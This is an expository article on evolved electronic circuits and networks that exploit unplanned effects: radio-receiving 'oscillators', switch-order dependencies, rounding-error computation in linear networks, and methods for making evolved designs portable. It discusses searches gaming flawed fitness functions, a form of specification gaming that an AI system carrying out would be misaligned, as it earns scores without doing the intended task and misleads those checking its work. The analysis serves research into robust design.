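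The search could use ten bipolar transistors. Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate on their own, but a transistor network oscillates only if its voltages and currents are set precisely, and random circuits almost never meet this condition. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, so the search had no partial successes to improve on. He therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise. A circuit that amplifies noise has at least one transistor working as an amplifier, and an amplifier can become an oscillator if some of its output feeds back to its input in the right way.

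A converter between the board and the PC turned the frequency of the output into a steady voltage, with 3 volts standing for 25 kHz. It responded only to signals larger than 10 millivolts. After loading each circuit, the equipment waited 5 milliseconds for the readings to settle and then took 20 samples, one every tenth of a millisecond. Bird and Layzell give the fitness function in two parts:

- if f is above 60 Hz: fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)
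- if f is 60 Hz or below: fitness = a

Here a is the average amplitude over the 20 samples, f, f_min and f_max are the average, lowest and highest frequencies, f_target is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. The 60 Hz limit excluded the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, which could otherwise have counted as oscillation. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency. A circuit whose readings range from 20 to 30 kHz and average 25 kHz gets two-thirds of the available frequency score, and a perfectly steady circuit at 12.5 kHz gets half.

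Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how these oscillators kept time. Thompson had once evolved an oscillator in simulation that combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slow beat. Bird and Layzell probed a typical circuit with an oscilloscope and ruled out that mechanism. They also simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected the real ones to have, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. They suspected that the switches played an important part, but they could measure the switches only from the outside.

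Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, which is 7.5 kHz for an oscillator at the target frequency. Transistors of the same type vary a great deal. Layzell's example is the BC109, whose current gain is typically 350 but can range from 200 to 800. A designer can build an amplifier with just two resistors around one particular BC109, but it would fail with a different one. The usual design works with any BC109 above a minimum gain, but needs about four times as many external components. Layzell's search did not reward circuits for tolerating this variation, because the equipment tested every candidate on the same ten transistors.

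### How some circuits became radio receivers

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. On the oscilloscope, their output was only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

A radio receiver needs an aerial, and the copper tracks of the circuit board served as one. The receiver also needs an input that draws almost no current, because such a short aerial picks up very little energy. The tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so hardly any of the signal was lost. The transistors amplified the signal, and once it exceeded 10 millivolts, the converter could measure its frequency.

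The signal earned points for its amplitude at any frequency. It could also earn points for frequency because the equipment sampled it for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and some of the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The converter may also have helped, since a device that takes milliseconds to settle can smooth out faster changes. In a longer test, the same circuits would have lost most of the reward for steadiness.

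The evidence that these circuits were radios is indirect. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. This response requires an extremely high input resistance, as does a receiver of this kind. Bird and Layzell do not describe switching off the PCs to see whether the signal disappeared, and their wording is cautious. They also do not say how many of these circuits there were, or how many of the ten unsuccessful runs ended with one.

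### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the real oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Bird and Layzell thought that tiny disturbances in the supply voltage were reaching the circuit.

After the researchers reloaded the circuit, it oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off, so it did not need the iron. It did need the PC to set its switches in the original order, and it failed to oscillate when they were set in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggested that the original order left behind some starting condition, perhaps an electric charge, that the circuit required. If so, the disturbance from the iron probably stopped the oscillation, and only reloading could restart it.

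Each test took at most about 8 milliseconds, including loading, so few circuits would have been disturbed in this way during scoring. The failure when the iron was unplugged is therefore evidence of sensitivity. The dependence on switch order is closer to exploitation, because the winning circuit would not have got its score with a different order.

Researchers at NASA had a similar problem with power supplies. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who led the Evolvable Systems Group at the Ames Research Center, describes experiments in which someone had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Fixing the wire often stopped many of the most promising circuits from working. Lohn gives no measurements, but his account suggests that such dependencies were not limited to the Sussex laboratory.

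### Scoring faults and physical dependencies

The radios went wrong in two ways. One was a scoring fault, in which a design scores well but fails at the intended task even under the conditions of the search. The other was a physical dependency, in which a design does the task in the laboratory but fails when something there changes. A researcher can find a scoring fault by leaving everything in place and measuring the design's behaviour more carefully, but finding a physical dependency requires changing the chip, the room or the equipment.

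A circuit that depends on particular conditions scores lower when those conditions change. A scoring fault may not cause such a drop, because the score can be equally wrong under all conditions. For example, Thompson's pass-through circuits would have received the same small, undeserved score on any chip with the same integrator attached.

The radios failed the more careful measurement because the oscilloscope showed that their frequency was unsteady, even in the same laboratory. If Bird and Layzell were right about the source of the signal, the radios also depended on the PCs. The NOT gate and the oscillators that stopped when the soldering iron was unplugged did work in the laboratory, so their scores were correct and their only fault was the dependency.

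Each problem needs a different fix. Sampling for longer would have exposed the fluctuating frequency, but a circuit that picked up a steady 25 kHz signal from a PC would still have passed. Metal screening around the board could have kept out the radio signals, but the formula would still have rewarded circuits for amplifying their own electrical noise.

Later accounts of the radio often leave this distinction unclear. The story is well known in discussions of AI, and How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom alludes to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell it in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning. They classify it as a case of an AI system exploiting a weakness in its environment rather than a flawed objective, though they acknowledge that the two categories overlap.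 But they also explain that the fitness function rewarded any output that looked stable for 2 milliseconds, even noise, which is a flaw in the objective. They describe the circuit's score as near-perfect, whereas Bird and Layzell say only that some circuits achieved high fitness.

### A new kind of sensor

Layzell told Salon that he reacted to the radio with "a mixture of respect and humor". In their paper, he and Bird present it mainly as an example of how new sensors evolve, rather than as a failure. They argue that it was only the second device ever to build a sensor in roughly the way nature does.

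Their example from nature is the mammalian middle ear. One of its three small bones descends from a bone that supported the gills of early fish and later propped up the jaw. The other two descend from the jaw joint of earlier vertebrates. Natural selection adapted all three for hearing step by step. Similarly, the radio's tracks were there to connect components and its open switch to separate them, but together they formed the input of a receiver.

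Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot in practice do the same, because the search can only choose among the links between sensor and environment that a programmer has already provided. They say a device can build a new sensor only if it exists in the physical world and its components have no fixed functions and respond to a wide range of stimuli.

This argument is convincing for the radio, because a simulated board would have received nothing from the PCs unless someone had included radio waves in the model. It is less convincing as a general limit on simulation, because programmers do not foresee everything their code allows. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated agents that used errors in a physics engine to move in ways nobody had planned.

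Bird and Layzell's precedent is an electrochemical "ear" made by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask in the 1950s. Bird and Di Paolo (2008) describe how it worked in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed. Because iron conducts better than the solution, each thread then attracted more current. Unused threads dissolved. Pask rewarded the system by increasing the current, which allowed more growth but did not determine its form.

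The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemicals and magnetic fields. One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to see whether the threads could learn to respond to traffic noise. Beer recalled Pask looking at the dish and saying, "It's growing an ear." In later experiments, Pask trained a system to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day. He also grew one that detected magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity.

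The evidence for the ear is weaker than the evidence for the radio. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the system, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. But the ear is a better example of a useful sensor, because Pask rewarded it for responding to sound. The radio's sensitivity to radio waves was useful only for getting a high score on a task the circuit did not perform.

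In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues recommended both devices to artists as models for interactive works that might behave in new ways. They attributed the devices' behaviour to relaxing many ordinary engineering constraints.

The same freedom makes the circuits hard to reuse. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that circuits which rely on very specific conditions and components "do not always generalise well". They compare them to organisms in stable habitats, where specialists do best, and note that generalists evolve only where conditions vary greatly. They also accept that constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out unconventional designs, including new sensors. That would have been a serious loss for their purposes, but an engineer who needs a thousand identical 25 kHz oscillators can't use a design whose frequency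 changes with every new set of transistors.

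## How evolved circuits were made to work on other chips and at other temperatures

In most of the searches described so far, every candidate circuit ran on one chip in one laboratory, so no candidate scored lower for depending on that chip or the conditions in that room. To get portable circuits, some researchers tested each candidate under more conditions or supplied a steady signal that a circuit could use for timing, and others excluded whole classes of design in advance. A group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also tried accepting the dependency and running a new search whenever the temperature changed too much.

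### Five chips and an operational envelope

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, returned to the tone discriminator, which had scored lower in another region of its chip and made errors when he heated or cooled it. Gordon and Bentley list the conditions that affected it: temperature, power supply, variations in fabrication, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. Limits on these conditions defined the operational envelope in which the circuit had to work.

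Thompson then evolved the final population of the original run further on five different FPGAs. His test equipment, the Evolvatron, kept the chips at the extremes of the conditions in which the circuits were meant to work.

The usual way to score a candidate on several chips is to average its results. In the notation used earlier, with n test conditions s₁ to sₙ:

fitness of d = [R(d, s₁) + R(d, s₂) + … + R(d, sₙ)] / n

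In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues write that D. H. Horrocks was the first to use such an average, in work with Y. M. A. Khalifa published in 1996. Horrocks averaged each candidate's fitness over many process variations, which are manufacturing differences between copies of the same component.

Suppose a circuit's wiring exploits stray capacitance on one chip, raising its score there by 0.2 but lowering it by 0.1 on each of four other chips. A search on the first chip alone favours this wiring. Over all five chips, the average changes by (0.2 − 0.4)/5 = −0.04, so selection works against it. If the wiring did no harm on the other four chips, the average would still rise by 0.04. Averaging therefore removes a dependency only if it lowers scores elsewhere in the tests. Using each circuit's lowest score would be stricter,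 because a gain on one chip would count only if the circuit had scored lowest there.

Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in four cases out of five. They do not say how well the circuits scored, or whether Thompson tried them on a sixth chip. A circuit that works on five chips cannot depend on a quirk of just one, but it could still rely on something all five share. Finding out would require testing it on a chip that was not used in the search.

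Testing only at the limits of the operating range also leaves the conditions in between untested. This is reasonable for the tone discriminator, because its band of uncertain frequencies moved up as the chip warmed and down as it cooled. It would be riskier for a circuit whose behaviour changed less regularly with temperature.

The main drawback of the method is the equipment it needs. Testing five chips side by side takes no longer than testing one, but each chip needs its own measuring circuit and some way of controlling its conditions. With only one test setup, a run like Thompson's original, which took two to three weeks, would take at least ten weeks.

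### A clock that the circuit could use or ignore

Delays and capacitances differ from chip to chip and change with temperature, so a circuit that must work on different chips and at different temperatures has little inside the chip to measure time with. In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) repeated the earlier experiment but added a 6 MHz oscillator signal as a better timing reference. The search could connect the signal or leave it unused. They again tested candidate circuits under a range of the conditions in which the final circuit had to work.

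The winning circuit used the 6 MHz clock. The clock goes through 300 cycles while a 10 kHz tone is high and 3,000 while a 1 kHz tone is high, which is plenty of information to tell the tones apart. On one chip at one temperature, stray capacitance can also be used to distinguish them, so circuits that use the clock have no advantage in the search. They gain one when the chip and temperature vary, because the clock's frequency does not change with the delays inside the chip.

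The new circuit still depended on an external 6 MHz clock, but an engineer can list that clock on a data sheet, which makes it a stated requirement instead of a hidden dependency.

Thompson and Layzell also simulated the design digitally in PSpice, a standard circuit simulator, and the simulated circuit behaved exactly like the real one. Digital simulation had failed for the original tone discriminator, so the match is good evidence that the new circuit did not need the unknown physical effect the old one had used for timing.

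The circuit was still unlike what an engineer would normally design. Its simulated waveforms contained many transients, the brief changes before signals settle, which conventional clocked designs ignore. Thompson hypothesized that evolution can find circuits that obey the digital abstraction, and are therefore portable, but lie outside the part of the digital design space that people search.

Thompson and Layzell introduced the clock and the varied tests together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. The 1998 result suggests that varied tests can produce some robustness in a population that evolved without a clock.

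### Mixing hardware and simulation

Researchers who evolve circuits in simulation face a similar problem when they try to build them. The computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues evolved many analogue circuits using SPICE, a detailed circuit simulator, but Gordon and Bentley report that the group could not build them. Such simulators often allow currents too high for any real component to carry. The simulated temperature was also always 27 °C, so selection did not favour circuits that also worked at 26 or 28 °C.

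Some circuits that the JPL group evolved in simulation failed on a programmable chip, and some that it evolved on the chip behaved differently in simulation. In 2000, Adrian Stoica and colleagues proposed mixtrinsic evolution, which uses both the chip and the simulator to test candidates. One version tests every candidate in both and combines the two scores. Another version requires less testing because it assigns each candidate to one or the other at random, and it may switch the candidate in the next generation.

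In the faster version, a circuit that works only on the chip can score well by luck if it isn't tested in the simulator. But if each generation's test is equally likely to use the chip or the simulator, the chance of avoiding the simulator for ten generations in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The same applies to a circuit that works only in simulation. A circuit therefore has to work in both to survive for long, and each test takes no longer than before.

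The original method needs a chip that a computer can reconfigure. The group later extended it to mixtures of simulations, such as a coarse and a fine model of the same transistor, or models of several manufacturing processes. This lets researchers search for portable circuits before any hardware exists, but the circuits may still depend on an assumption that all the models share.

Gordon and Bentley mention that Stoica's group also suggested reversing the method, to reward circuits that behave differently on the chip and in simulation. This would favor designs that use physical effects missing from the simulation, the kind of designs engineers want to avoid when they need portable circuits.

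### Gates that passed their tests and failed in use

Stoica and colleagues wanted an evolved design that a factory could make as an ordinary fixed chip. They observed that evolved circuits, their own and others', did not normally work outside the specific model and narrow conditions used in the search. Several of their own logic gates had failed because the score had not measured some behaviour that an engineer would expect of any gate.

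One was an OR gate, which should output 1 if at least one input is 1. During evolution, the simulator applied the four possible pairs of inputs in only one order: 00, 10, 01, 11. The correct outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1, so the output had to rise once but never had to fall. The evolved gate did this well, but when the researchers later tested it on a longer sequence, its output fell very slowly.

To remedy this, they tested transitions between inputs as well as the inputs themselves. For an OR gate, the sequence 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00 includes every change of input that should change the output. It has seven steps instead of four, so the simulation takes longer.

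An evolved AND gate had a different fault. Its inputs led to the source or drain of its transistors, the two terminals between which current flows. The gate worked when its output only had to charge a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage deteriorated when the researchers connected it to a copy of itself. Logic gates are useful only if they can drive other gates. A search can check this by connecting each candidate's output to a copy of that candidate, which tests both how strongly the circuit can drive a signal and how much current it draws from the circuit before it.

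An evolved NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, worked for microseconds but gave wrong answers when the simulation lasted for seconds. The group had evolved several such gates, which worked only if the inputs changed before the charge inside the circuit drained away. Human designers assume that a gate will hold its output as long as its inputs stay the same, so nobody had put this requirement into the fitness function. A search that uses only slow signals produces slow gates, so the group recommended testing on both timescales.

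These gates show that a circuit can be overfitted to the order and speed of its test signals, just as it can to its hardware, even in a simulation with no stray coupling or chip-specific quirks.

### The NAND/NOR gate

Stoica and colleagues then used these lessons to evolve a gate that changes its function with its supply voltage. At 1.8 volts it is a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and at 3.3 volts it is a NAND gate. They knew of no conventional design for such a gate. The evolved circuit has six transistors and is more compact than a circuit that selects between separate NAND and NOR gates.

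Each candidate was a list of transistors with their types, sizes and connections. The first circuits had three or four transistors, and later ones could have up to 30 components. Most of the group's experiments ran 40 candidates for 400 generations, or about 16,000 tests, and used a simplified model of the transistors to save time.

The search included three of the new precautions. It tested every change of input that should change the output, allowed inputs to connect only to the transistors' gate terminals, and ran each simulation for 1.5 seconds to catch circuits that relied on draining charge. The researchers attached a copy of the gate to its output only at the end, because attaching one to every candidate would have taken too long.

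The finished design worked in simulation with the chip maker's complete transistor model and with a model of another 0.5-micrometre process. The group then had the circuit made in an HP 0.5-micrometre process. Its measured response to all the input sequences agreed very well with the simulation. According to Stoica and colleagues, this was the first fixed chip made from a circuit whose structure was evolved.

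The gate also worked when the researchers varied either supply voltage by 10% in each direction (1.62 to 1.98 volts for one function and 2.97 to 3.63 volts for the other), and at −20 and 200 °C. The search had used only the nominal voltages and temperature. The researchers do not mention heating or cooling the manufactured chip, so the temperature results may come from simulation alone.

This gate tolerated conditions that were never tested during the search, partly because its simulated transistors had no individual quirks to exploit and partly because the extra tests excluded some of the fragile ways of producing the right output. But neither fact guaranteed that it would work at 200 °C. Stoica and colleagues write that most, but not all, of the circuits they evolved with partial testing passed the same voltage and temperature checks. They could therefore keep the testing partial during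 evolution and discard the circuits that later failed. If very few had passed, it might have been quicker to include the extreme conditions in the search.

The result therefore supports careful testing more than it supports mixtrinsic evolution as the group first described it. No candidate in this search ran on hardware, and all of them used the same transistor model. The researchers warn against relying on an evolved circuit's performance outside the points tested during evolution.

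### Excluding designs in advance

The rule about gate terminals prevented the search from producing circuits with the AND gate's fault, whereas the extra tests relied on selection to remove them. A transistor's gate terminal is insulated, so a circuit that takes its inputs there draws almost no steady current from whatever drives it. The rule cut the time Stoica and colleagues needed to evolve gates that could drive each other by almost a factor of ten.

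The Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba used another rule of this kind, a ban on feedback. Without feedback, gate delays affect only how soon the answer arrives, so a working circuit will keep working in any conditions in which its gates still behave as logic gates, including untested ones. Testing circuits on a finite set of chips cannot guarantee this.

But such a rule can also exclude every solution. Each cell on Thompson's chip responds in less than 5 nanoseconds. In a circuit of 100 cells without feedback, a signal can pass through each cell's logic only once, so, ignoring the wiring, an input can affect the circuit for no longer than half a microsecond. The tone discriminator had to distinguish pulses of 50 microseconds from pulses of 500 microseconds. A purely digital circuit of this size could not have done this with no feedback and no clock.

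Gordon and Bentley distinguish between rules that always apply to a search and preferences expressed through the score. The Tsukuba group used a preference when it evolved a finite state machine, a circuit that steps between a fixed set of states. The score favoured such machines, but the encoding allowed other circuits too, and true state machines appeared only towards the end of the runs. Gordon and Bentley could not tell whether going through other kinds of circuit first had helped.

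Researchers also disagreed about how much restriction makes a search easier. The Tsukuba group proposed building circuits from larger, useful blocks to give the search fewer choices. Thompson replied that larger blocks make each mutation a bigger jump, which can leave the search little better than guessing. The gate-terminal rule, which saved a factor of ten, shows that some restrictions help a great deal, but it still let the search vary single transistors.

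### Tolerance that comes from mutation

A search can also produce some robustness without extra tests or rules. Thompson pointed out that genetic algorithms drift towards designs that most mutations do not harm, and that this could help. An evolved design should often survive a hardware fault that has the same effect as a mutation.

Thompson's example was a robot controller that stored its behaviour in a memory chip. Every bit of the memory was also a bit in the genetic string, so a memory cell stuck at 0 or 1 had much the same effect as a single mutation. The evolved controller was quite robust to such faults. But Thompson could not easily produce equally good controllers by any other method, so he had no fair comparison to show that evolution had caused this robustness.

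This tolerance to mutation probably does little to help a circuit work on another chip or at another temperature. A single mutation changes one cell or one connection, whereas heating a chip changes the delays of all its cells together. The tone discriminator evolved under steady mutation for thousands of generations and still made mistakes at 43 °C.

### One controller in two halves of a chip

A more recent experiment with repeated runs gives stronger evidence that varied tests work. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues used a chip built at Heidelberg University with a 16-by-16 array of cells, each acting as a transistor of adjustable width and length. During evolution, the real chip controlled a simulated wheeled robot, which had to move around an arena without hitting anything.

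In one set of runs, the search used only the top half of the chip. After about 300 generations, a typical controller drove the robot in a growing spiral and then in laps around the arena. When the researchers loaded the same configuration into the bottom half and moved the inputs and outputs to match, the robot just spun on the spot. They repeated the experiment ten times, and every controller worked only in the top half.

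Each candidate was already scored over several trials, and they then changed the scoring so that each trial ran in a randomly chosen half of the chip. All ten runs of this version produced controllers that worked equally well in both halves. A typical controller took about 500 generations to emerge, about two-thirds more than without the change. The change required no extra hardware.

Together, the two sets of runs show that the failures were avoidable. The chip could support controllers that worked in either half, but the search did not find them until the score depended on working in both. The method resembles domain randomisation in machine learning, which varies the conditions of a simulation during training.

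Like Thompson's experiment, this one did not test the evolved circuits on silicon that had played no part in their evolution. The researchers had only one chip, and the successful controllers had already been run on both halves of it during evolution. Garvie and colleagues write that the result "strongly suggests" the method would also work between chips. That is plausible, but chips can differ in ways that two halves of one chip do not.

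The controllers did have to adapt to a different kind of hardware change when the researchers connected the chip to a real robot instead of a simulated one. The researchers had measured the noise in the robot's motors and distance sensors and added the same amount to the simulation. With the real robot, a controller that found a coloured target in an empty arena achieved 96.3% of its score in simulation. In an arena with obstacles, the figure was 93.1%.

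### Charge left over from earlier tests

Garvie and colleagues also found a dependency on the chip's recent history. They evolved circuits to distinguish the spoken words "charge" and "move", and noticed that the scores of a whole population sometimes dropped suddenly. Some configurations had been improving with repeated tests, most likely because charge was building up in parasitic capacitances, and these had spread through the population. When a new variant discharged the capacitance, they all lost the benefit at once.

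Other configurations scored well at first and then got worse over many tests, even though their bits had not changed. In both cases, a circuit's score depended on what the chip had been doing before the test, much as some of Bird and Layzell's oscillators depended on the order in which a PC had set their switches.

The researchers began loading random configurations onto the chip between tests, so that a circuit could no longer depend on charge left behind by an earlier test of itself or a related circuit. Every solution they found after this change kept its score over long periods of testing. The researchers could make this fix without knowing where the charge was, because they only needed to know that the chip's history mattered.

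The researchers also tested each word-recognition circuit several times, because noisy scores make it easier for a fragile circuit to be selected by chance. They ran at least three tests per circuit and continued until they were 95% confident that the true average lay within 5% of their estimate, or until they had run 25 tests.

### A multiplier that never became general

Varying the tests does not always produce a general design. *Aspects of Digital Evolution* (Miller and Thomson, 1998) studied the evolution of digital circuits, including a multiplier for two three-bit numbers. This multiplier has only 64 pairs of inputs, so a program can check them all. But the number of possible inputs doubles with every extra bit, so larger circuits would have to evolve using only a sample of their inputs.

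Gordon and Bentley summarise Miller and Thomson's attempts to evolve a multiplier by testing circuits on only a subset of the input pairs. The search did not find a general multiplier when it used the same subset throughout. It also failed when it drew a new random subset in every generation, although over a long run these subsets would have covered every input pair many times. Gordon and Bentley suggest that the evolving population had little memory in this problem. A circuit could gain a correct answer on the current inputs by losing one on inputs that were no longer being tested.

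This pressure can be weak. Suppose a circuit is wrong on four of the 64 pairs, and each generation tests 16 pairs chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the four is (48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61), or about 31%. When that happens, the faulty circuit gets a perfect score, so selection does not favor a correct circuit over it.

Random sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because Garvie and colleagues also assigned their trials at random and succeeded every time. But they had only two conditions, so a controller that failed in one half of the chip was likely to be tested there again within a few trials. Thompson's method tested candidates on several chips, so a candidate's failure on any one chip was also likely to be noticed soon.

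Two chips of the same type also have more in common than two rows of the multiplier's table. The chips have the same cells and wiring with slightly different delays, so a circuit built on a sound principle can work on both, while each row of the table is a separate requirement. Imamura, Foster and Krings, whose work Gordon and Bentley also review, argued that small samples of test cases work badly when every case carries the same amount of information about the task, as in this multiplier. They expected better results on problems where many input values do not matter.

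Miller and Thomson had more success with circuits that calculate square roots. Some were acceptable even though the search had used an incomplete set of inputs, provided that the missing cases affected only the low-order bits of the answer, where an error changes the result only slightly. An approximate square root can be useful, so these circuits had to meet a lower standard than the multiplier did.

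### Searching again at a new temperature

The JPL group's other approach was to replace a circuit when it failed, so no circuit had to be portable. Space missions may need electronics that work at −220 °C on Neptune or above 470 °C on Venus, and no fixed circuit works over such a range. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) let a circuit fail and then evolved a replacement on the same chip, at the temperature that had caused the failure.

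The researchers' chip had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches, and about 5,000 bits set its configuration. A separate processor ran the search. Many of the tests took less than two milliseconds per candidate, so a complete run could finish in about 20 seconds. The researchers heated the chip with a jet of hot air aimed through a hole in a ceramic shield.

The first circuit was a half-wave rectifier, which passes one half of each wave and holds its output steady during the other half. A version evolved at room temperature had a total error of about 4,500, compared with an average of 100,000 for the random circuits that the search started with. Its output became badly distorted at 280 °C. A new search at that temperature found a circuit that clearly worked as a rectifier again, with an error of about 6,000. The group also restored an amplifier with a gain of two at 245 °C.

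A low-pass filter, which had to let a 1 kHz tone through and weaken a 10 kHz tone, recovered less completely. Engineers measure such changes in decibels, and a loss of 6 decibels halves the amplitude.

| Filter | Change in the 1 kHz tone | Further loss at 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested at 27 °C | +3 dB | 14 dB |
| Same circuit at 230 °C | −12 dB | 4 dB |
| Evolved again at 230 °C | +1 dB | 7 dB |

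Heating reduced the wanted tone to about a quarter of its input amplitude. The new circuit brought the tone back to slightly above its input amplitude, but separated the two tones by only half as many decibels as the original circuit.

These experiments show that a search can find circuits that work with the components as they behave at 230 or 280 °C, even when a circuit designed for ordinary conditions fails. Thompson had seen a smaller version of this when his population recovered within 100 generations in a new region of its chip. But the new circuits may work in as narrow a range of conditions as the ones they replace. Keymeulen and colleagues do not report cooling them to see whether they still worked at room temperature.

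In 2004, NASA Tech Briefs described a method in which engineers would evolve several circuits, each for a small part of the temperature range, and the system would switch between them. In a simulation, an AND gate evolved for 27 °C gave increasingly wrong outputs as the temperature rose to 180 °C. A second search at 180 °C found a circuit that closely approximated the right behaviour. Keymeulen and colleagues suggested that engineers could find good configurations before launch and store them in memory, so that a spacecraft would not always have to search for them itself.

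A spacecraft that runs the search itself needs test signals, a record of the correct response, and a processor that still works when the circuit fails, so that it can judge each circuit it tries. In the JPL experiments, the processor stayed at room temperature while the chip was in the hot air. The switches inside the chip also have to work. Above 280 °C, they behaved like fixed resistors whatever the control voltage, so the search could no longer change the circuit.

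## Networks that compute with rounding errors, and language models that are sensitive to them

The evolved circuits used electrical effects that their logic diagrams left out. A neural network on an ordinary digital chip can't use such effects as long as the chip's gates work as designed. But the chip's arithmetic isn't exact, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Evolutionary search can find networks that compute with these rounding errors. Language models' answers can also change when the rounding changes, but this doesn't show that any of the models relies on a particular kind of rounding.

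### A linear network that did more than a linear network can

Each layer of a neural network normally ends with a nonlinear function, and without one the extra layers are pointless. Suppose the first layer turns the input x into W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is a table of weights and b₁ a list of constants, and the second layer does the same with W₂ and b₂. The result is

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

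A single layer with weights W₂W₁ would give the same output, and the same argument works for any number of layers. One linear layer can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the layer outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), it must output 2 for (1, 1), because the effects of the two inputs add up.

In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster showed that computer arithmetic breaks this rule very close to zero. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The smallest positive number it can hold at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Less precise "denormal" numbers fill the gap between this and zero, but TensorFlow, the machine-learning library Foerster used, switched them off for its own operations. Any result of those operations closer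 to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶ became exactly 0, an error known as underflow. Matrix multiplication came from another library, which kept denormal numbers on.

Foerster's program divided the first layer's results by 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the network's final outputs by the same number. In exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel. In TensorFlow, dividing 0.4 gave 0.8 × 2⁻¹²⁶, which was too small to store and became 0, while dividing 0.8 gave 1.6 × 2⁻¹²⁶, which was large enough to store. This underflow set every value between −0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and left the others unchanged.

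This is enough to compute exclusive or. Suppose the first layer calculates u = x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.4 × (x₁ + x₂), and the second layer outputs u − 2.5v:

| Inputs | u | v on paper | v after underflow | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In exact arithmetic, 2.5v always equals u, so the output would be 0 for every input. Running these weights with denormal numbers switched on would also give outputs of almost exactly 0.

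Foerster tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network of three linear layers. When trained with backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, the network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images. Foerster then trained the same network with evolution strategies, a method related to genetic algorithms, and kept the values small enough to underflow. Its accuracy rose to more than 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images.

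Foerster's network exploits rounding errors. His post gives no score for the trained weights with denormal numbers switched on, but without underflow the network is equivalent to one linear layer, and the backpropagation result indicates how well such a layer does. The dependency was not hidden, because Foerster already knew about the effect and scaled the numbers so that the search could use it. Nobody had planned for Thompson's circuit to use whatever effect let it keep time.

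### Why backpropagation misses the effect

Backpropagation works backwards through the network's formula and multiplies the derivatives of its operations. In the formula, dividing by 2¹²⁵ has the same derivative everywhere, but on the machine the result stays constant while the value being divided is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it jumps at either edge.

In the example above, with inputs (0, 1), backpropagation calculates that the output will fall steadily as the weight of 0.4 on the second input increases. But the output stays at 1 until the weight reaches 0.5, then drops suddenly to −0.25. Underflow therefore changes the measured loss, but the calculated gradient does not steer the weights towards a useful underflow.

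Evolution strategies estimate the direction from measured scores instead. The program makes N copies of the network, adds a different random change to the weights of each, and runs them all. It then calculates

g = [F(w + σε₁)ε₁ + … + F(w + σε_N)ε_N] / (Nσ)

Here w is the current list of weights, each ε is a random list of the same length, σ sets the size of the changes and F is the score. The program moves w a small step along g, towards the changes that scored well. Since F comes from running the network, it reflects the effects of underflow and anything else the machine does. Averaging over many copies also smooths out the jumps, because the share of copies on each side of a jump changes gradually as w moves.

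The method needs many runs, which long restricted it to small networks. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made it about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. They build each random change to a table of weights from two much thinner tables. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights then needs as few as 2,000 random numbers per copy instead of a million.

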